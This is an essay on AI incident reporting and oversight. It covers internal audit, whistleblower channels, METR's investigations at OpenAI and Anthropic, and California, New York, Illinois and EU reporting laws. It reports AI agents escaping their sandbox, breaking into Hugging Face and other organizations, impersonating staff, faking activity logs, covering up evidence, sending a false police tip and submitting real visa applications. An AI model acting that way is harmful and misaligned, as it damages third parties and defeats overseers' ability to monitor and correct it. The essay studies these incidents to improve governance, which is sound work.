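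The list cannot show how common such behaviour is, because METR found more than 100 cheating attempts in its own tests and included only the most interesting. METR also says that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

After the Hugging Face attack, METR urged AI companies to log incidents systematically and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The researchers would need to run the models involved, read full transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it suggests publishing basic facts from a narrower inquiry first. That would be a sensible compromise because other companies can check their own systems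 for a problem before anyone has explained its cause.

Two smaller organizations have shown how candid such reports can be. In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, which tests AI systems, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, for answers that did not exist, tried to break into its database and impersonated its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they twice returned to the real one. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, notes that both organizations published accounts in November, although nobody had been harmed and no regulator required it. Trajectory even disclosed that its oversight had lapsed when a manager went on medical leave. But each organization knew that the other would publish, which gave it a strong incentive to be open. A company investigating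 a purely internal near miss would lack that incentive.

Some governments want to share lessons from AI incidents more widely. On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

### Reports as evidence in court

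A useful incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to establish the same facts. Even the report of a near miss can later become evidence. If a receptionist reports that a hospital's AI assistant almost cancelled a patient's chemotherapy, and a month later the assistant does cancel chemotherapy, the report would prove that the hospital knew of the danger. Lawyers may therefore tell staff to write as little as possible.

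ASRS only partly answers this objection. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among thousands of others, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, and most readers would recognize an account of the Hugging Face attack without a name. The FAA's immunity also protects individuals from a regulator's penalties, not airlines from passengers' lawsuits. Extending that protection to lawsuits against AI companies could deprive the people they harm of evidence.

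Lawmakers could shield the incident report itself and leave the underlying logs and emails available to courts. A 2005 law gives American hospitals some legal protection for the safety information they share with specialist organizations. But HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) concluded that this programme had fallen short of producing learning and improvement nationally. Companies may need legal protection to share information candidly with each other, but it has not been enough in hospitals.

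The objection is weaker against reporting inside a company, because an employer can promise not to discipline staff for honest reports without waiting for a new law. Avoiding written reports carries a legal risk too. A court let Blue Bell's shareholders sue its directors for having no system to monitor food safety.

### Incidents that staff do not recognize

Immunity won't lead an employee to report an event that they think is normal, and the hospital studies suggest that this happens often. The inspector general recommended that federal agencies agree on common definitions of harm. The agencies accepted the recommendation, but the inspector general's website still lists it as unimplemented.

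Better definitions would help, but defenders of incident reporting also want staff to report events without first having to judge whether they matter. NASA's slogan is "When in Doubt, Fill it Out!", and its analysts decide what matters. They can also connect reports from people who have never met. If OpenAI had run a similar system, the team that saw the message board in May could have reported it just for being odd, and an analyst might have linked it to the alert of 27 June. The drawback is that analysts must spend time reading reports that mostly turn out to be harmless.

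People also learn what to look for from published reports. Matias and Zhang (2026) observe in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the Hugging Face attack, other developers quickly identified similar incidents they had not previously discovered or disclosed.

But staff cannot report an event that nobody saw. In July 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer writes that Anthropic did not detect this until late September and told the police in early October. Another of its models was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's live website, in May and August. A company needs automated alerts to catch such events quickly.

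A company can also use the inspector general's method to find out how many incidents its staff and alerts miss. Reviewers would read a random sample of agents' logs, list the incidents they found and check how many someone had already reported. METR's record suggests this would work, because none of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence. By October, however, METR was warning that AI systems had started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, so companies will need to keep the logs where agents cannot alter them.

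## The case for channels that bypass management

An incident report is little use if the managers who receive it keep it to themselves. Boeing's directors, for example, allegedly never saw employees' warnings about the 737 MAX. Auditors, lawyers for whistleblowers and many critics of the AI industry conclude that no report is reliable if it is controlled by the people it might embarrass.

Managers can control a report without deleting anything. They can choose a question that avoids the awkward subject, hand over only some of the records, or edit the final text. The table compares three independent channels on these points: internal auditors who answer to the board, whistleblowers protected by law, and outside investigators.

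| | Internal audit | Disclosure by staff | Outside investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question | The head of audit proposes a plan and the board approves it | The employee | The company and the investigators, by agreement |
| Who has access | Auditors, in principle to everything they need | The employee, to whatever the job reveals | The investigators, to what the company shares |
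| Who can edit the result | Nobody outside the audit team, if the board protects it | Nobody edits the original, but someone may summarize it for directors | Usually the company, by redacting confidential material |

### Internal audit

Banks, listed companies and public bodies routinely employ internal auditors to check whether their controls work. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) consider how a developer of frontier models could do the same. The chief audit executive, who heads the team, reports directly to the board. Auditors stay out of the operations they examine, and an engineer who joins from a safety team should wait before auditing controls she helped design.

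Suppose OpenAI had asked such a team to examine how it handled security alerts. An auditor might have picked 30 alerts at random and asked who assessed each one, what they knew and why they closed it. If the sample had included the alert of 27 June 2026, she would have learned about the agents' message board and could have told the directors without the security team's permission.

The company first has to decide what the auditors should examine. Testing the models gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it requires scarce specialists and the results soon go out of date. Checking the surrounding systems, such as logs and access controls, takes more ordinary computer-auditing skills. Reviewing governance is cheapest, because auditors mostly read documents and interview people. In such a review, auditors could have asked who had the authority to restart OpenAI's tests. But good paperwork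 can hide bad practice. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach but had not patched known vulnerabilities.

Choosing auditors involves a similar compromise. Employees know the company and can work within its security, but outsiders may accuse them of bias towards their employer. An outside firm looks more independent, but it needs access to the company's secrets and may hope to sell it consulting services. The paper favours an in-house chief audit executive who can bring in specialists for particular audits.

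Deciding how often to audit is harder. Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year, and even a rapid, unscheduled review takes six to eight weeks. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks after the alert of 27 June. Audits are therefore better at finding bad habits, such as closing alerts without comparing them with earlier ones, than at stopping a particular incident. Software that audits records continuously would be faster, but it is expensive to build and someone has to check that it works.

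Under professional standards, auditors should have unrestricted access to the information they need. At an AI company, this could include model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. A thief could use them to copy the model, so Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms and time-limited access to reduce the risk of theft. If the company still withholds technical evidence, the auditors should tell the board that they can offer only limited assurance. Without incident records and interviews, they can check only whether a procedure is well designed, not whether anyone follows it.

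The paper names no frontier AI company that has adopted internal audit for these risks, and it is uncertain whether any has done so since. Google and Meta have internal auditors, as large listed companies generally do, but that is weak evidence that the auditors examine dangerous capabilities or internal deployment. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many frontier developers have signed, may encourage adoption. Signatories must make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage systemic risks, and report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but they can do this without an audit department.

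### California's protection for staff

Staff who handled an alert know about it even if no auditor picks it for review. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), an AI safety law in force since January 2026, gives some of them a legal way to report concerns without going through their managers.

The law requires a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to provide a reasonable internal process for anonymous disclosures. An employee can use it if she believes in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. The company must update her monthly on its investigation and any action it has taken.

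The company must also share these disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It does not have to share them with an officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing. The law separately forbids the company to retaliate against an employee who has reasonable cause for such concerns and takes them to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate.

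This is one of the few legal rules that require information about AI risks to reach directors, but it has several weaknesses. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An on-call security engineer would probably qualify, while a researcher who happened to find the agents' message board might not. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Few people who saw the message board in May would have thought it that dangerous. California also sets a high threshold for companies' own reports. The state said that the Hugging Face attack fell below it, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

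Quarterly sharing is also slow. A company could receive a disclosure on 6 July, share it with directors at the end of September and still comply. The company designs the process, so the first person to read a disclosure may be a lawyer who reports to the chief executive. If only four people knew about a problem, their manager may easily guess who reported it.

A board could fix much of this voluntarily. It could open the process to every employee and contractor, accept any safety concern, and have an outside service send each message to a director the same day.

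### What whistleblowing uncovers and what it costs

Most of the evidence on whistleblowing comes from fraud cases. For a 2024 report, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners collected 1,921 cases that its members had investigated. Tips exposed 43% of them and internal audit exposed 14%. About half of the tips came from employees.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of the cases, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). Employees revealed 41% of cases in health care and 14% in other industries. In health care, someone who exposes fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money it recovers, so the difference suggests that rewards encourage people to come forward.

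Neither study can establish what share of all wrongdoing employees reveal, because nobody can count the frauds that stayed hidden. But both suggest that a board relying on auditors alone would miss a lot of wrongdoing.

Whistleblowing can severely damage an employee's career. In 82% of the cases where Dyck and his colleagues could name the employee, that person reported being fired, leaving under pressure or having their responsibilities significantly changed. This figure probably overstates the average risk, because it omits people who stayed anonymous or whose managers quietly fixed the problem. It is still high enough to deter many employees who depend on their salaries.

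Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 that the company formally warned him after he sent directors a memo criticizing its security, and that the memo contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his departure. In May 2024, after Vox reported that former staff could lose equity they had already earned if they criticized the company, OpenAI released them from those terms.

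A protected channel is most useful to someone who recognizes a danger and expects managers to suppress the warning. An anonymous hotline would have been little help to the on-call staff at OpenAI who misjudged the 27 June alert. It might have helped the team that noticed the message board in May, but only if someone there was worried and felt ignored.

### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

Outside investigators can ask questions that staff have not thought of. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of their work.

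| Subject | Terms and access |
|---|---|
| Time at OpenAI | Six days over three visits, between 29 July and 16 August |
| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July, as defined by OpenAI |
| Questions | Seven, on the models, their instructions, actions and reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the influence of the test |
| Records | About 1,300 agent transcripts, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board |
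| Staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Not available | The model mainly responsible, and direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Redaction | OpenAI could remove any non-public information, apart from the general scope and terms |
| Payment | No fee, but about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis |

The agreed period began on 26 June, so it included the alert of 27 June. Press accounts gave the period as 7 to 13 July, as did Greenblatt (2026) in a summary under the same title. Those shorter dates fairly describe the evidence, because nearly all the transcripts came from those days.

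The investigators still could not judge how OpenAI had handled that alert. Both sides had agreed that the investigation would not cover how well the company's safeguards worked, how far the security compromise extended, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims. Their work therefore provides strong evidence about what the agents did, but almost none about what OpenAI's leaders knew.

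OpenAI also asked for the seventh question, on whether the hacking test, ExploitGym, had contributed to the agents' misconduct. This was sensible, since many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, but it also drew attention to a cause outside the company's management. The agreed questions did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced the behaviour.

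OpenAI gave the investigators more access than the two days on site it had first planned. For the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a broader set of 1,196, some of which they already had. They had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but on the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually for an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others. If they had stopped after two days, they might have published a much poorer account of how the attack worked.

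There were over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (fragments of text) long, which was too much for three people to read even in six days. They gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, although Greenblatt estimates it accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

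### METR at Anthropic

In a report on the risks from its models, published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). METR had access to the internal version of the report for review.

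Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

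This shows why it matters who edits a report. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, but a regulator who read only the public version would have formed too favourable a view of its monitoring.

METR's review, by Jurkovic and colleagues, was based solely on Anthropic's internal report, so the reviewers could assess the report's reasoning but not look for facts it had left out. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Anthropic's comments led to minor changes in wording and method, but METR did not change its conclusions.

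Five days before the review appeared on 20 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun a different arrangement with METR, giving a METR team access like an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

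METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, state that Anthropic had made redactions and describe the important ones in general terms.

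The deeper access also gave METR grounds to question Anthropic's assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use on 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Readers can learn of this doubt but cannot check much of the evidence behind it.

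Outside scrutiny can also reveal incidents indirectly. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering material for METR, company staff found more transcripts containing a fourth break-in, from January, that the automated search had missed. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Anthropic's employees found the fourth break-in themselves, but they might not have looked again if METR had not been waiting for the files.

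### Trust, dependence and secrecy

Defenders of reporting through management worry that independent channels weaken it. A manager who learns of a problem from an auditor's letter to the board may become defensive, and staff may stop raising problems with the manager. Frequent audits also take safety teams away from their work. If everyone can report a problem to someone else, fewer people may feel responsible for fixing it.

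Companies can avoid some of these drawbacks. An auditor can show a manager her findings and print his response beside them, as long as he cannot change or delay them. The board can leave him responsible for fixing the problems. Some evidence also suggests that internal channels help companies. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied more than a million reports to internal whistleblowing systems, most of them used by American companies. Companies with more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and less costly litigation. Well-run companies may attract more reports, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that such channels generally damage trust.

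Dependence on the company is a more serious problem for outside investigators. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to Anthropic, and that the company can revoke any authority it grants METR. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but SE Gyges rejects the comparison because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

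Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting investigators after future incidents, and they acknowledge that this affected some of their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their findings on the seven questions. Their account of the agents' behaviour deserves considerable trust, since much of it is unflattering to OpenAI. The report doesn't criticise OpenAI's managers, but nothing can be inferred from this because the investigators had agreed not to assess the managers' response.

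METR's defenders can reply that a dependent investigator is better than none. METR takes no fees for these assessments, and it publicly disagreed with parts of Anthropic's risk report while relying on Anthropic for access. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, so it depends less on one evaluator's judgement, although each still needs the company's permission. A stronger remedy would be a contract, signed before any incident, that guarantees investigators a minimum period of access and lets them choose their own questions. Government-mandated audits would go further because the company could no longer decide whether to admit an auditor.

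The need for secrecy is the companies' best argument for keeping control. A leaked description of a safeguard could help an attacker get past it, and details of training methods are valuable to competitors. Investigators can reduce the risk by working on the company's premises and computers. They can also report whether a redaction hides anything important. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in March 2026, it received material missing from the public version and judged the company's redactions against four criteria. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could state that no company had removed anything important to METR's conclusions without the report noting it.

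A company has much less need for secrecy when the reader is a director, because directors already have a duty to keep its secrets. Wijk and colleagues included more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning in their private report to OpenAI, but the company allowed only thirty in the public one. OpenAI could have asked the investigators to send the private report straight to the board's Safety and Security Committee, before any manager had commented on it.

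## The case for telling governments about AI used inside companies

METR could examine OpenAI and Anthropic only on terms the companies accepted, but a government can require disclosure by law. The researchers and lawyers who want such a requirement worry most about internal deployment, because developers tend to use their best models internally before anyone else can.

### Why the strongest systems are the hardest to see

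*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, sets out the case for telling governments. If a model can do some of the work of AI researchers, the company that built it can use it to build a better one and pull further ahead of its rivals. The company therefore has a reason to start using a new model internally at once, and perhaps to delay selling it. The paper describes two dangers. The first is that a model secretly pursuing its own goals could gain access to more and more of the company's systems while it helped with research. The second is that a company could become powerful enough to disrupt democratic institutions before any government noticed.

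The Hugging Face attack supports part of this argument, because most of the damage came from a model that OpenAI used only for research. The prediction that companies would sell less has weaker support so far, because they have kept releasing new models.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why a model used in-house may need more oversight than one sold to customers. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to change the company's code or start training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. Yet regulators see little of this internal use. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site, and with drugs, where companies submit trial plans to the regulator before testing begins.

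Researchers found three gaps in the rules that American and European lawmakers had passed or proposed by January 2026. The first is unclear scope. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but a model that writes a company's code could count as either research or ordinary business. Rules in California and New York cover models that a company uses "extensively" internally, but don't define the word.

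Another gap is that the rules are written for products with fixed versions. A company can retrain an internal model or connect it to new tools at any time, and California's law does not specify which changes require an updated disclosure between quarterly reports. OpenAI's agents left the first note on their message board on 12 May 2026 and began taking Hugging Face's data on 11 July, so at most one quarterly report would have been due in between.

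The hardest problem to solve is that regulators don't know which AI systems exist. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would let officials demand a company's code and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. They also couldn't enforce the rules until a company released a system.

### What companies would disclose

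Stix and colleagues' proposals are mostly for companies. They want companies to test models for scheming before internal use, limit which staff can use the models and for what, set up two internal oversight bodies, and plan with governments for emergencies. They also propose that companies share a description of each system's capabilities, test results and safeguards with selected staff and government agencies before internal use begins. They suggest that governments could offer help with energy and security in return.

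Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, turn this idea into a list of questions. The list would also cover publicly sold models if the developer uses them for sensitive work, such as training or testing other models. This is sensible, because a model that can alter its successor's training data is a risk whether or not the public can buy it.

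The table gives one question from each of their four categories, with answers OpenAI could have given on 6 July 2026.

| Category | Question | Possible answer on 6 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones in areas such as hacking? | One research model is more capable than anything on sale |
| Usage | What tasks do they perform? | Among others, hacking tests with the usual safety filters off |
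| Safety mitigations | How does the company monitor them? | Monitors read agents' reasoning in much other work, but not in these tests |
| Governance | What worrying behaviour does the company look for, and how will it respond? | Agents have reached the internet and cooperated across tasks; no agreed response |

An official who read these answers together would have had good reason to ask whether the tests should resume the next day. But someone would have had to combine what different teams knew to write the last answer, as they would for a good report to the board.

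### What the laws require

As of July 2025, only China and the European Union required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) examines. All three laws apply to frontier developers, which Illinois defines as companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Illinois calls a frontier developer "large" if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

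The table is current as of December 2026. New York's column reflects the final version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
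| Who reports incidents | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| What triggers a report | Injury, catastrophic harm or dangerous deception of the developer | As in California | As in California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties protecting fundamental rights |
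| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if someone could die or be seriously hurt | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours if someone could die or be seriously hurt | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Does internal use count? | Yes; large developers also summarize their assessments of its risks, usually quarterly | Yes, with similar summaries | Yes, with similar summaries | Disputed for models never placed on the market |
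| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline for New York, and only for incidents that had definitely taken place, but legislators negotiated stricter terms, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The change in when the countdown starts may matter as much as the shorter deadline. A company in California that is still investigating can argue that it has not yet discovered an incident, while in New York strong suspicion will be enough to start the countdown.

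The state laws require little detail. Under the text of SB 53 published by Counsel Stack, a report of an event gives its date, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use. The quarterly filings summarize whatever risk assessments the company has carried out. Kwon and Casper point out that neither California nor New York has an independent way of checking them. Illinois is the only one of the three states that will require annual outside audits, starting in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

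The public learns less about a model used only inside a company than about one made available to others. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to publish a report on a model only when they deploy it, which the act defines as making it available to a third party. Developers send summaries about internal use to the state in confidence. Illinois and California exempt these summaries from public-records requests and limit access to officials with a specific need to know. Both states allow officials to share incident reports with the governor, lawmakers and the federal government, but neither explicitly allows them to share the summaries in the same way.

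### Why California's law did not cover the Hugging Face attack

On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. His conclusion follows from the definition of a "critical safety incident", which all three states share and which has four categories.

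| Category | Did the attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Theft of, changes to or unauthorized access to a model's weights, causing death or bodily injury | No, nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage) | No, the harm was far smaller |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | No, nobody was hurt |
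| Deception of the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the deception category soon after the attack in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, or might simply have used every available means to solve the task. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to elicit an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That overstates the exception, which appears only in the deception category and covers only tests meant to produce the deception.

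Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, was the hardest to meet. The attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries, which is much less severe than a disaster that kills 50 people.

The case for reporting has since become somewhat stronger. Investigators found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks much more like deception. The statutory definition of catastrophic risk also lists two kinds of conduct that the agents engaged in, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control. A lawyer could argue that an AI system that does both on a small scale has shown that it might do so on a large one. But a company's lawyers could argue the opposite in good faith, and a company deciding whether to report itself will tend to prefer that reading.

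According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the final changes to the bill in 2025 added the condition of "death or bodily injury" to the definition. Without that condition, loss of control of a frontier model would have been enough, and it would have been hard to deny that OpenAI lost control of agents that broke into another company.

### Whether a report would have helped

OpenAI told the public about the attack on 21 July, a day after making the connection, so a report on the attack itself would have given California little warning. The state could have received an earlier, more useful report if the law had covered agents that reach the internet or take over a server, whether or not anyone was hurt, and if staff had recognized each event at once.

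| What staff found | Due under a 72-hour rule | Due under a 15-day rule | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents on the internet, 26 May | 29 May | 10 June | New training run began on 11 June |
| Suspicious activity in the research network, 27 June | 30 June | 12 July | Tests resumed on 7 July |
| Agents in control of a server, 5 July | 8 July | 20 July | Agents first extracted Hugging Face's data on 11 July |
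| Link to Hugging Face, 20 July | 23 July | 4 August | OpenAI had already gone public on 21 July |

The state would have received three reports before the breach under a 72-hour deadline, but it might have received only one under a 15-day deadline, just before the training run. California's emergency office had no authority to halt the tests, and it might not have understood the reports. But if an official had called to ask whether the events of May and June were related, OpenAI might have compared them.

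Arnold and Llerena want regulators to be able to ask whether the company had seen similar incidents before, how long detection took and how it plans to restart testing. If OpenAI had been required to answer a question about previous incidents, regulators could have learned about the 27 June alert weeks before the company described it publicly.

### Whether the European duty applied

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises them. Two parts of the wording make it unclear whether this requirement covered the Hugging Face attack.

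DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes serious harm to property and breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, whether caused directly or indirectly. Breaking into servers and stealing credentials might count as property damage. If the agents took personal data, a breach of data-protection law might also qualify as a serious incident. But the Act does not specify how serious the harm must be.

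Sources also disagree about which models the duty covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* argues that Article 55 applies once a company has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI never sold the research model that did most of the damage. Kwon and Casper read the European rules more broadly. They argue that incident reporting applies throughout a model's life, and that a system can come under the Act when a company puts it into service for its own use.

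*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (Lawfare, 2026), concludes that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. It also notes that OpenAI disclosed the attack to the AI Office. If GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model involved, was on the European market, its part in the attack could have triggered the duty to report. It would be harder to establish that the duty covers an attack by the research model alone, though such an attack could be just as harmful.

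OpenAI has been inconsistent in reporting other incidents. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about the German wiki its agents had taken over, but it would not say when the report arrived. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the law required the report, since nobody was hurt and no important service stopped. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report about a separate security incident known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). The AI Office already knew about it and was in contact with the company.

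The code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, gives companies some encouragement to report when in doubt, because it recognizes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Unlike the Act, it also covers near misses. Hennis explains that a signatory must reassess its safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that its risks are no longer acceptable. But the company carries out the reassessment itself and need not report each near miss to the AI Office.

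Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information in October about their models' attacks on outside organizations. The office had found the documents that the companies provided voluntarily to be insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, but lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The power to request information may prove more useful than the reporting duty because officials can use it after reading about an incident in the news, though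 it does not help them learn of incidents that a company has kept quiet.

### California's response

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, announced an investigation into the attack.

On 22 August OpenAI called for lawmakers to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It had previously opposed the law, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The change is significant because a company might be expected to resist a wider duty to report just after an embarrassing incident. But OpenAI could also expect tougher rules after the attack, and it could influence them by supporting amendments.

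Three weeks later, a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could notice the missing documents because OpenAI was supposed to publish them, but it could not have noticed that a confidential summary about internal use was missing.

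Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, which would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had reason to defend his bill, but OpenAI would at least have had an outside auditor who could ask how it contained its agents.

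In September 2026 Newsom revived parts of the bill he had vetoed by ordering state agencies to develop new safety plans, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order brought in outside experts to recommend changes to the law. He also told agencies to carry out two newly signed laws faster. One creates a framework for organizations that verify AI safety, and the other creates a register of AI auditors.

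The recommendations came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main ones:

- The state, instead of each company, would set minimum safety standards.
- Independent testers would check models during training and development as well as deployment.
- Companies would have to report more kinds of safety incident.
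- Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down a model, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
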